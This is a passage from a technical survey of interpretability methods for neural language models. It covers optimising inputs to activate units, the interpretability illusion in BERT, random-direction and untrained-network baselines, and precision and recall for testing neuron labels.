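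A researcher can test the first objection by shuffling the words of the top contexts, as Qian and colleagues did with their determiner unit. The second is harder to test, because the researcher would have to guess the missing concept. Poerner and colleagues therefore constructed inputs that activate a unit as strongly as possible. These inputs don't always reveal a second concept. If every food word added 3 to the unit's activation, the strongest five-word input would consist entirely of food words.

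### Gradient ascent on words

Unlike training, gradient ascent on an input keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input. It computes how the activation $f$ would respond to a small change in each input number, then moves the numbers in the direction that raises $f$. Computer vision researchers were constructing images this way by 2009, according to *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. This works for images because a slightly altered image is still an image. Words are discrete, so moving an input halfway from *pizza* to *salad* does not produce another word.

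Poerner and colleagues tried four ways around this problem. The simplest treats the embeddings $\mathbf{E}=[\mathbf{e}_1\dots\mathbf{e}_T]$ like pixels:

$$\mathbf{E}\leftarrow\mathbf{E}+\eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\mathbf{E}},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The resulting vectors needn't belong to any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest real embedding was only 0.24, which is an angle of about 76 degrees. Replacing each vector with its nearest word therefore changes the input drastically, and the activation can collapse.

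The second version optimises a choice of words instead. Looking up embeddings is the same as computing $\mathbf{E}=\mathbf{X}\mathbf{M}$, where $\mathbf{M}$ contains the embeddings of all $V$ words and each row of $\mathbf{X}$ is one-hot, with a 1 for the chosen word and 0 for every other. If the entries of $\mathbf{X}$ can take any value, gradient ascent can change them gradually. But the entries can become very large or negative, which produces inputs unlike any in training, such as 7 times the embedding of *pizza* minus 3 times the embedding of *on*.

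The third version applies a softmax to each row, $\mathbf{p}^{\mathrm{smx}}_t=\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{x}_t)$, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The best input can still be a blend of words, such as 50% *pizza*, 30% *sandwich* and 20% *calzone*. The final step keeps only the top word at each position, and *pizza* alone may activate the unit much less than the blend did.

The fourth version, the Gumbel-softmax, adds noise and a temperature $\tau$:

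$$\mathbf{p}^{\mathrm{gbl}}_t=\mathrm{softmax}\left[\tau^{-1}\left(\log\mathbf{p}^{\mathrm{smx}}_t+\mathbf{g}_t\right)\right],\qquad g_{t,v}=-\log(-\log u_{t,v}),$$

with each $u_{t,v}$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This form of noise has a useful property: the word with the highest value after adding it is a random draw from $\mathbf{p}^{\mathrm{smx}}_t$. In the example, *sandwich* comes first in 30% of draws. The table shows one such draw, with noise of 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3 for the three words:

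| Word | $\mathbf{p}^{\mathrm{smx}}$ | With noise, $\tau=1$ | With noise, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| sandwich | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.997 |
| calzone | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.000 |

Poerner and colleagues lowered the temperature slowly during the optimisation, because choosing single words from the start would have made it unstable. At a high temperature, the network receives a blend of words at each position, so the gradient carries information about many words at once. As the temperature falls, the input approaches one word per position, and the measured activation gets close to that of a real sequence.

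### Results on Imaginet

They compared all four versions against corpus search, using their own implementation of Imaginet trained on 566,435 captions. The targets included 160 randomly chosen units of the projection layers, which come after the GRUs and correspond to the matrices $V$ and $L$. A unit in the visual projection layer is one coordinate of the predicted image vector. A unit in the language model's projection layer is the score, before the softmax, of one vocabulary word as the next word.

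For the GRUs themselves, they optimised groups of correlated units instead of single units. They grouped the units by complete-linkage clustering, which defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their least similar members. This prevents a chain of pairwise similarities from joining units that have little in common.

Only the Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search. Poerner and colleagues compared the two methods on the same targets using paired t-tests, which divide the average difference by its standard error. The optimised inputs did better in all four comparisons, with $p<0.001$. The absolute $t$ values were 23.5 and 33.6 for the visual and language projection layers, and 14.1 and 21.7 for the corresponding GRU groups.

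These are large values, but an effective optimiser should win this contest. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ sequences of five words, including every 5-gram in the captions, while half a million captions contain only several million 5-grams. The tests show that the Gumbel-softmax searches this space well, which the other three versions failed to do. They leave open whether the corpus contexts had given a wrong idea of any unit. For that, one has to read the inputs:

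| Projection unit | Best corpus 5-gram | Optimised 5-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Visual 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |
| Visual 657 | fighter jet flying in formation (31.25) | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight (37.82) |
| Language 314, *umbrella* | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
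| Language 522, *race* | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |
| Language 973, *left* | a giraffe looks to its (10.64) | fest stares stares to their (13.22) |

The odd spellings are entries in Imaginet's vocabulary. For the pizza unit, the optimised input scores a third higher than the corpus 5-gram, but a reader would probably label the unit "food" based on either one. The same goes for the aircraft unit.

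Poerner and colleagues report only one case, the "race" unit, in which optimisation revealed another concept. The corpus 5-gram mentions only a horse, while the optimised one adds motorcycles. However, they compare the optimised 5-gram with only the single best one from the corpus. A list of the top 20 might well have included a motorcycle race, since captions about motorcycle races exist and the network presumably learned the association from them.

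The optimised 5-gram also doesn't show how much *motocycles* contributed. Optimised inputs can contain words that look irrelevant, such as *fangs* in the pizza unit's input and *phrases* in the aircraft unit's. Replacing *motocycles* with a neutral word and measuring the drop from 13.32 would show how much it contributed to this input.

The pizza unit and the "race" unit are not hidden units of the kind described by the top-context lists. The value of the "race" unit is a weighted sum of all 1,024 units in the Textual GRU. It has no fixed upper limit, so it can reach 13, while each GRU unit stays between −1 and 1. One group of GRU units might respond to horses and another to motorcycles, with both raising the score of *race*, so the example can't show that any single GRU unit has two meanings. The meaning of the "race" unit is also known in advance, because a high value makes *race* a more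 likely next word. The optimised input shows which words lead the network to that prediction.

### Function words and unnatural text

Poerner and colleagues conclude that the visual model seems to ignore function words. This conclusion doesn't require the optimised inputs to resemble real captions, because *with* and *a* were available at every position and the optimisation selected other words.

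The result shows that function words raise these units' activations less than content words do, but not that the units ignore them. The optimised input has only five positions, so a preposition that adds 2 to the activation loses its place to any noun that adds 3. The effect of function words could be small or zero, and inserting *with* or *of* into a finished optimised input would help to tell which. Chrupała and colleagues had already found that scrambling captions makes image retrieval worse, so the Visual pathway can't be treating a caption as an unordered set of nouns.

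The language model's inputs answer the first objection more directly. The optimisation could have ended the inputs for *umbrella* and *left* with any words, but it still produced "under an" and "to their", so the grammatical endings of these units' corpus contexts are more than a by-product of grammatical captions. It is unclear how much syntax this demonstrates, because the first three words of "campbell lawn raincoat under an" have no grammatical structure, and a model that had merely memorised the phrase "under an umbrella" could produce the same ending.

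A more general worry is that training never shaped the network's response to strings like "fangs calzone raspberries". In image recognition, unconstrained optimisation often finds adversarial examples, inputs that produce a strong response for reasons unrelated to what a person would see in them. A high activation on such an input is a property of the function the network computes, but may have no bearing on how the network processes captions. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* also warns that constructed sentences are often nonsensical and hard to analyse in isolation.

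### Optimised inputs for BERT

The Gumbel-softmax worked less well on a larger network. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied it to BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, which processes all the words of a sentence together. They started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron, so the method only had to improve on a good input. In one run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but in many others it ended lower than it started. The method sometimes failed even when it could change only one word.

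When only one word could change, they could try the entire vocabulary and see what the optimisation had missed. In one sentence the best word was *hands*. The falling temperature had reduced its weight early on, and the optimisation ended with three candidate word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. For another neuron the best word was *for*, and the words with the most similar embeddings produced much lower activations. Gradient ascent has little to guide it towards a strongly activating word when words with similar embeddings activate the neuron only weakly.

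In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) object to the Gumbel-softmax for the opposite reason. They argue that forcing the result to consist of words assumes that words describe a neuron well, which ought to be tested. Their method, feature textualization, lets the entries of $\mathbf{X}$ take any value, like the second version above, and then compares the resulting vector with real word embeddings.

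They optimised input vectors for 924 neurons, with one free token in each input. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best of BERT's 30,522 vocabulary items. The vectors' average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124. If BERT's embeddings pointed in random directions, an arbitrary vector would have a similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest word, so the optimised vectors don't resemble words. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most.

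Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words and that verbal descriptions of them are unfaithful. The 3% figure supports this less strongly than it seems to. BERT only receives the embeddings of real tokens, so the other 97% of the range may never occur when it processes text. A description that covers everything a neuron does on real sentences would be useful even if impossible inputs could activate the neuron much more strongly. Each input also contained only a single word without context, so the test had little chance of revealing neurons that respond to phrases. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the optimised vectors might be adversarial.

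The results for groups are more encouraging. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, then optimised an input for the whole group without using the word again. The embedding nearest to the optimised input was that of the original word in 67% of cases with groups of 250 neurons, and in none with groups of ten. This shows that unconstrained optimisation can recover a known answer when the group is large enough, which supports Poerner and colleagues' decision to optimise groups of GRU units. It doesn't show that BERT stores words in sets of 250 neurons, because the word itself determined which neurons were in the group.

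### Swapping words in newer models

Later methods mostly avoid blends and change one token at a time. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, start with random 12-token texts and use the gradient to estimate, for every position and every vocabulary item, how much a swap would help. They sample swaps from the 512 best estimates per position, run each new text through the model, and keep the texts that score highest on

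$$f(\mathbf{t})-\lambda H(\mathbf{t}).$$

$H$ is the text's average cross-entropy under a language model, so it is high for gibberish. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method penalizes unnatural text. No single value of $\lambda$ suits every neuron, so the method maintains eight texts with different values, and the reader can compare a fluent text with a strange one that activates the neuron more.

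One neuron in Pythia-12B, a transformer language model, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The optimisation also found rare triggers, including the misspelling "exmaple", and texts that combine several of these phrases. Thompson and colleagues say that a search of existing text misses such combinations. This resembles the second objection to corpus search, because separate triggers add up in an input that nobody would write.

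However, the label "example" fits this neuron only at activations above about 5, and many unrelated texts produce activations up to 5. Thompson and colleagues warn that the most activating text can misrepresent what a neuron usually does. Optimisation and lists of top contexts both have this weakness, and optimisation may make it worse by searching for even higher activations. A single optimisation run can also stop far too early. Across 60 runs with different random starts, the highest activation for the "example" neuron varied from 2.4 to 10.2.

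When optimised text has to be fluent, it seems to beat a corpus only for some targets and some definitions of fluency. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers and compared optimised texts with the best of 100 million corpus tokens. The optimised texts did better without a fluency limit, but slightly worse than the corpus when their cross-entropy was kept below 6.

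In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) report a much larger advantage for optimisation. They applied the same method to 205 sparse autoencoder features from two newer language models, and the optimised text beat the strongest corpus example for about 95% of the features. But they allowed a cross-entropy of up to 9, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, compared with 400 for a limit of 6. The two limits aren't strictly comparable because the texts and models differ, but the looser one probably explains part of the gap. Learned features may also be easier targets than random directions.

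Graham and colleagues describe a feature whose list of top corpus examples was too narrow. The examples suggested that the feature responded to recent celebrities, but optimised texts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. This is better evidence for the second objection than the "race" unit is, because the comparison includes several corpus examples and the optimised texts change the label.

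All these comparisons treat a higher activation as a sign of a better description. Poerner and colleagues state this as an assumption and don't test it with readers. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tests it with three raters, one of them an author. They judged optimised texts for 60 sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from "no discernible pattern" to an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples. For texts from a token-swapping method without a fluency penalty, activation and rating correlated at 0.645. Texts with a higher activation than the best corpus example were nearly always interpretable. Adding a fluency penalty didn't noticeably improve the ratings, which suggests that a string of odd words can be readable enough if it contains the right ones.

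Raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples, and they gave a text the highest rating only if it matched those examples. An optimised text that revealed a second concept missing from the corpus would have got a lower rating. The correlation therefore supports using activation to find the pattern in the corpus examples again, but not to find patterns they omit. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) instead optimises the feature's label, scoring it by how accurately a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations.

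Cardoso and colleagues also found that the gradient poorly predicted the effects of individual swaps. Swaps with the best estimates were only slightly more likely than others to raise the activation, although they included most of the large gains. For a network as small as Imaginet, a researcher could do without the gradient, because trying each of 10,000 words at each position of a 5-gram takes only 50,000 short runs, which a modern computer can finish quickly. Starting from a unit's top corpus contexts and changing one word at a time would keep the inputs close to real captions. It would also show which words the unit's activation depends on and which substitutes activate it just as strongly.

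## When a coherent list of contexts misleads

The entries in a unit's list of top contexts may share a convincing theme for reasons that have little to do with the unit. If the corpus is narrow, almost any selection of sentences will seem to have a theme. If the network gives similar sentences similar hidden vectors, even an arbitrary combination of units can produce a themed list. And if similar words have similar embeddings, a list can have a theme even when the recurrent weights have learned nothing. Researchers can check for these problems by comparing a unit's list with lists from another corpus, from random combinations of units, and from a network with random weights.

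### The same unit in another corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT. The corpora were Quora questions (164,246 sentences), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085). For each sentence, they recorded the final hidden vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence, then ranked the sentences by single coordinates of this 768-dimensional vector.

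Coordinate 221, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call neuron 221, seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus. Its top Quora questions ask what a song means. Its top passages from the question-answering dataset begin with a date and report an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, its top sentences describe a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists would probably have labeled the neuron with confidence. Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

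"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the corpora and partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. The four corpora occupy different regions of the vector space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. The highest-ranked sentences in each corpus therefore come from different regions. Within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other, so the top ten often come from one cluster and share its theme.

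To test the second part of this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely the distances between the top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others ($p=0.0004$). The difference supports their explanation, but a perfect match would score 1, so clusters of neighbours may account for only some of the patterns.

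Recurrent networks seem to have similar clusters. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) compares hidden vectors with the states of finite automata, which are simple machines whose correct state is known at every step. In well-trained networks, standard clustering methods grouped together the vectors that belonged to the same state. Natural language has no known correct states to compare against, but the result makes it plausible that a GRU's top contexts can also come from one cluster.

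Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a network could represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves in a certain direction in activation space, wherever one starts. If it is dataset-level, this is true only in the region that one corpus occupies. If it is local, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them. A top-ten list can look the same in all three cases, but only a global concept justifies a label meant to hold for any text.

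Some neurons do seem to represent global concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. The count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs in a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four corpora. The 1.9% is far above chance, because if the five groups were in random order, a steady change would occur with a probability of 1 in 60 in one corpus and about 1 in 13 million in four independent corpora. The tokens whose counts changed steadily most often included *can*, *is*, *was* and *that*, which a reader looking for a topic would hardly notice.

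Activation levels also matter when a neuron's top-ten lists from two corpora disagree. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of corpora. In the other pairs, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. A neuron that responds to songs still has a top ten in a corpus without songs, and those sentences may share a theme by accident while activating the neuron much less. Two unrelated lists are therefore stronger evidence against a label if their activations are similar.

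Running this comparison on a recurrent network requires no retraining. The researcher feeds the second corpus to the network, stores the new activation matrix and prints the two lists with their activations. For Imaginet, captions from another collection would be a better choice than newspaper text, which would have many words replaced by UNK and sentences unlike anything in training. The researcher could also remove every caption that mentions food from the validation set and rank the rest. If a supposed food unit is almost as active in contexts about vehicles as it was in those about food, the label "food" is too narrow. Activations that barely rise above 0 would support the label.

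### Neurons that predict a particular word

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give two reasons why their readings of neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia may avoid the illusion. They study only "next-token neurons", whose outgoing weights closely match the embedding of one token. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$s_i=\max_{t}\ \langle \mathbf{w}^{i}_{\mathrm{out}},\mathbf{e}^{t}\rangle,$$

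where $\mathbf{w}^i_{\mathrm{out}}$ contains the neuron's outgoing weights and $\mathbf{e}^t$ is the embedding of token $t$. A neuron that promotes *as* has this effect in every corpus, because its weights are fixed.

Their other reason is that they drew their contexts from the Pile, a mixture of datasets that includes books, code and academic writing. They ran 10,000 texts through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. Each of 50 such sets included texts from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and 36 included texts from four or more. A pattern that appears in both code and novels is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one corpus.

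Both reasons are partly convincing, but they support different parts of a label. The weights show which word a neuron promotes, not which contexts activate it. A mixed corpus gives better evidence about the contexts, but a single ranking can hide differences between the datasets in the corpus, since the one with the highest activations may fill most of the list. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Ranking the contexts separately for each component of the Pile would have tested this directly.

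A researcher can check a unit's outgoing weights in the same way in Imaginet's Textual pathway, but not in its Visual pathway, which outputs unnamed image features.

### A random combination of units

Each unit is one of infinitely many directions in the space of hidden vectors. A researcher can rank contexts by a random direction by drawing a random weight for each unit to form a vector $\mathbf{v}$, then sorting the contexts by $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t$ instead of by unit $j$'s activation, $h_{t,j}$. If lists from random directions are as coherent as lists from units, coherence is not evidence that a unit has a special meaning.

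The comparison between units and random directions goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who applied it to image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In a network for handwritten digits, both the images that most activated a unit and those that scored highest in a random direction shared features such as a round lower stroke. They found the same in AlexNet, a network for photographs, and concluded that the semantic information is in the space as a whole and not in the individual units. Their evidence is printed rows of images, which they did not have anyone judge without knowing their source.

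Bolukbasi and colleagues added such judgments. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences, knowing the corpus but not whether the sentences were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or a random sample.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| 33 random directions | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
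| 29 random samples | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The patterns were also about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. Because the samples were small, the results are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction, but they show no sign that neurons had an advantage.

Counting each annotator's judgment separately, annotators found a pattern in 19 of 58 readings of the random samples (33%). They also differed widely in how many patterns they reported. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. A researcher who reads a thousand lists alone and without a baseline could therefore find hundreds of themes in lists that have none.

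Random directions produce themes because they also pass through the clusters. Suppose a corpus has 50 topics with 500 contexts each. Suppose also that, in a random direction, the topics' average scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the contexts within each topic vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring topic will typically average about 2.25 and the second highest about 1.85. Roughly 17 of the top 20 contexts then come from a single topic, even though the direction is random.

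A few unusual sentences can also appear in many lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places across all 768 neurons, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10%, so outliers don't explain it. It would still be worth counting how many units in a recurrent model share a top caption, because 50 such units don't provide 50 independent pieces of evidence.

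### Why captions make themes likely

Captions describe everyday photographs, so a few subjects recur often, which raises the chance of finding a theme in any list. Bolukbasi and colleagues required a pattern to cover at least three of ten sentences. If every caption belonged to one of five equally common topics, ten random captions would include at least three on the same topic 99% of the time. With 50 equally common topics, the figure would be about 4%.

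Real captions fall between these cases, and a reader can also notice shared grammar. *A man riding a* describes surfers, cyclists and skateboarders, so ten captions about different sports may still seem to share a pattern. The 14% rate for random samples of BERT's corpora could therefore be too low for captions. A researcher should measure the rate again with random trigrams from the same captions, shown in the same format as the top contexts.

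These points apply to the ten units that Kádár and colleagues show in their preprint. Random sampling would be very unlikely to produce a list in which every trigram mentions teddy bears. But a direction that happens to give high scores to the teddy-bear cluster could produce the same list, and having five captions for each photograph makes that cluster tighter.

For Imaginet, the comparison needs only the stored activation matrix $M$, since multiplying $\mathbf{v}^{\top}$ by $M$ gives the score of every context. It is sensible to divide each row of $M$ by its standard deviation first, because units with much more variable activations would otherwise dominate the sum. The researcher then mixes lists from, say, 50 units, 50 random directions and 50 random samples, hides their origin and gives them to at least two readers. All lists should follow the same rules for duplicate n-grams and for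 captions of the same photograph.

### Whether single units are special in a GRU

GRUs and LSTMs have equations that treat single units differently from other directions, so the results for image networks and BERT may not carry over to them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the coordinates of a layer a privileged basis if something in the architecture, such as an activation function, encourages features to align with them. Without such encouragement, a network could represent its features equally well in any directions, so it makes little sense to ask what one coordinate means.

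Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, describe a recurrent network without a privileged basis. It has no activation function or gates:

$$\mathbf{h}_t=W_{x_t}\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}_{x_t}.$$

Consider a recurrent network that has no activation function and updates its hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ using a separate matrix and vector for each input character. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $Q\mathbf{h}$ and adjusting the other weights to match leaves the predictions exactly the same, but the list of top contexts for unit 12 can change completely. The lack of an activation function did little harm to the network's predictions. At about 1.3 million parameters, its loss on Wikipedia text was 1.58 bits per character, compared with 1.59 for a GRU, though it did worse than the GRU at smaller sizes.

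An activation function removes most of this freedom. In general, $\tanh(a+b)$ is not a weighted sum of $\tanh(a)$ and $\tanh(b)$, so mixing two units before applying the function can't be reproduced by mixing them afterwards. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag prove that if two networks in a class that includes Elman's with tanh produce the same outputs for all input sequences, then, apart from exceptional cases, their units are the same except for their order and signs. In a linear network, the outputs would determine the units only up to an arbitrary change of basis.

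Li and colleagues found that separately trained image networks have units without a match. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function, because theirs did not. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with gates, and it assumes that any vector can be an input, while a sentence model receives only the embeddings of its vocabulary.

Gates make the case for single units stronger. Take two GRU units with update gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and let both candidates be 0. The first unit keeps 10% of its old value and the second keeps 90%. Now consider the direction $s=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt{2}$, together with $d=(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. After one step,

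$$s_t=0.5\,s_{t-1}-0.4\,d_{t-1}.$$

How much of $s$ remains depends on $d$, and no single gate controls it. If a model must learn to keep one piece of information while discarding another, the simplest solution is to store them in different units. But if both gates were 0.5, the equation would be $s_t=0.5\,s_{t-1}$, and this direction would hold its value as well as either unit does. The argument is therefore at least as strong for groups of units with similar gates as it is for single units.

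Image networks provide some evidence that the architecture matters in practice. *Network Dissection* (2017) counts the visual concepts that a layer's units detect by comparing the image regions where each unit is active with regions that people have labelled. In AlexNet, randomly rotating the 256 units in one layer reduced the number of distinct concepts detected by 80%, although the rotated vectors contained the same information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop for both networks it tested.

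*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) links this drop to the activation function. Rotation reduced the share of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50, but not in two networks that had no activation function at the corresponding point. BERT's final hidden vector also comes from an addition and a normalisation, with no activation function afterwards, so Bolukbasi and colleagues may have tested neurons at a point where there was little reason to expect them to be more interpretable than other directions.

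That doesn't explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference in AlexNet, where *Network Dissection* found a large one. *Network Dissection* used a stricter test, in which a detector has to match a labelled concept across a whole dataset, whereas a row of top images passes if a viewer can see any common feature. Random directions may often pass the easier test and fail the stricter one. Reading a list of top contexts is close to the easier test.

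*Toy Models of Superposition* also warns that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features align with it. In the recurrent models that Ming and colleagues studied, nearly every word changed almost all the hidden units, and a single unit could respond strongly to many words. The next layer can use any direction as easily as a single unit, because $L$ and $V$ compute weighted sums. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) argues that most recurrent units have no clear interpretation and analyses the whole hidden state instead.

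If the argument from gates is right, GRU units should beat random directions on a strict test, and the advantage should shrink when the random directions combine only units whose gates behave alike. The rotations described above were all done on image networks, so they can't show whether this holds for GRUs, but a researcher with a trained model and its activation matrix could run both comparisons in an afternoon.

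### A network with random weights

Even an untrained recurrent network can produce lists with shared words. If a GRU starts with small random weights and no biases, the input to each update gate is close to 0, so the gate is close to 0.5, as in the invented food unit. A trigram therefore covers nearly everything that affects the activation.

The candidate depends mainly on the current word. Each unit multiplies the word's embedding by its own row of weights, which gives every word a fixed number and so ranks the whole vocabulary from the start. If *skateboard* happens to get an unusually high number from unit 40, the unit's top trigrams will include "on a skateboard", "riding a skateboard" and "with his skateboard". A reader would call it a skateboard unit, although the network has learned nothing about skateboards.

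With trained embeddings, even random recurrent weights can produce lists of n-grams with related meanings. *Pizza* and *sandwich* have similar embeddings after training, so a random row of weights maps them to similar values. If one of them activates a unit strongly, the other probably does too, and the list seems to be about food. That theme comes from the embeddings, not from anything the GRU has learned about sentences.

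In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested random weights on a large scale, using sparse autoencoder features instead of recurrent units. They trained the autoencoders on vectors from Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and from randomised versions of the same models. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation based on text that activated the feature, then used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in new examples activated it.

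Trained and random networks scored similarly in many settings, especially in the larger models. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding scored close to chance. This fits the account above, since a unit can only favour *skateboard* if the word has the same embedding each time.

The result did not hold for the smallest models, whose randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. An autoencoder also learns from the network's vectors, even when the network is random, whereas listing a single GRU unit's top contexts involves no further learning. Heap and colleagues'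 result shows that readable explanations can arise without a trained network, but not how often they would in an untrained GRU.

They did find that features of random networks tended to activate on one token or a few, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and increases as the activation spreads over more tokens. A simple version for top contexts is the entropy of the last words of the n-grams. Twenty contexts that all end in *very* have an entropy of 0, and a list divided equally among *his*, *her* and *their* has an entropy of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats.

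By this measure, the single-word units in the preprint of Kádár and colleagues, such as the one for *very*, are no better evidence of training than units an untrained network could produce. The Textual possessive unit, which responds to *his*, *her* and *their*, is better evidence. But the embeddings could already represent those words as similar, and only a comparison with them can show whether the GRU added anything.

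The comparison for Imaginet needs at least two untrained versions. One has random embeddings and a random GRU, and shows how many lists share a word by accident. The other combines the trained embeddings with a random GRU, and shows how many themes the embeddings can explain. The random weights should have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, as in two of the randomised versions that Heap and colleagues tested. Larger weights push a GRU's gates further from 0.5, so some units hold their values for longer. A random network that keeps its small initial weights might therefore be too weak a baseline.

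The same baseline would help interpret the mutual information scores in the 2017 paper, because an untrained unit can also favour articles such as "the" by chance and so score well on dependency labels. The median score for the units of a random GRU would show how much of the Textual pathway's association with grammar requires training.

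## Predicting the rest of a unit's activity from its label

The preprint's electronics unit has two labels that fit its printed contexts, "home electronics" and "small objects in a jumble". New captions might show which is right. A unit for electronics should be highly active on a caption about a laptop on an empty desk and inactive on one about a drawer full of buttons, while a unit for jumbles should do the opposite.

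To test a label, a researcher turns it into a rule that picks out tokens, such as "every word for a food". The rule predicts a high activation at those tokens and a low one everywhere else. The researcher then runs the network on held-out text, which wasn't used to choose the label, and compares the predictions with the activations. For Imaginet, the held-out captions should describe different photographs from those whose captions suggested the label.

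### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of high activations that occur with the labelled concept. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that bring a high activation. Both can be read off the invented table for mutual information, in which 5% of tokens have a high activation, 10% are food words and 4% are both:

$$\text{precision}=P(\text{food}\mid\text{high})=\frac{0.04}{0.05}=80\%,\qquad \text{recall}=P(\text{high}\mid\text{food})=\frac{0.04}{0.10}=40\%.$$

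A top-k list can show a label's precision but not its recall. Every entry is a context where the unit is highly active, so a reader can count how many entries fit the label, but a food word that leaves the unit inactive never appears. A unit that responds to all food and a unit that responds only to food on a plate could both produce 20 contexts about food. To measure recall, a researcher has to collect food words from the held-out captions and look up the unit's activation at each. With a random sample of 100 food words, a recall estimate of 40% would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

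The precision of a top-k list also applies only to the highest activations. For example, the unit described earlier that reaches 4.8 for food and 4.1 for vehicles would have perfect precision for "food" with a threshold of 4.5, but not with a threshold of 4.

Accuracy, the share of tokens the rule gets right, can mislead when a unit is rarely active. In the table, the food rule is right on about 93% of tokens, but a rule that always predicts a low activation is right on about 95%. Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts the tokens where the rule and the unit are both inactive.

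Many papers on neuron descriptions swap the names "precision" and "recall". They treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their "precision" is the share of predicted activations that occur, which is recall in the sense used here. For example, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) classifies the test by Zhou and colleagues as a measure of recall, but they counted how many of a unit's top images fitted a theme, which is precision in the sense used here. It also lists studies that use other scores, including F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), intersection over union, and correlation. The food label would score 0.53, 0.36 and 0.54 on these, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure.

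### Building a graph from the top examples

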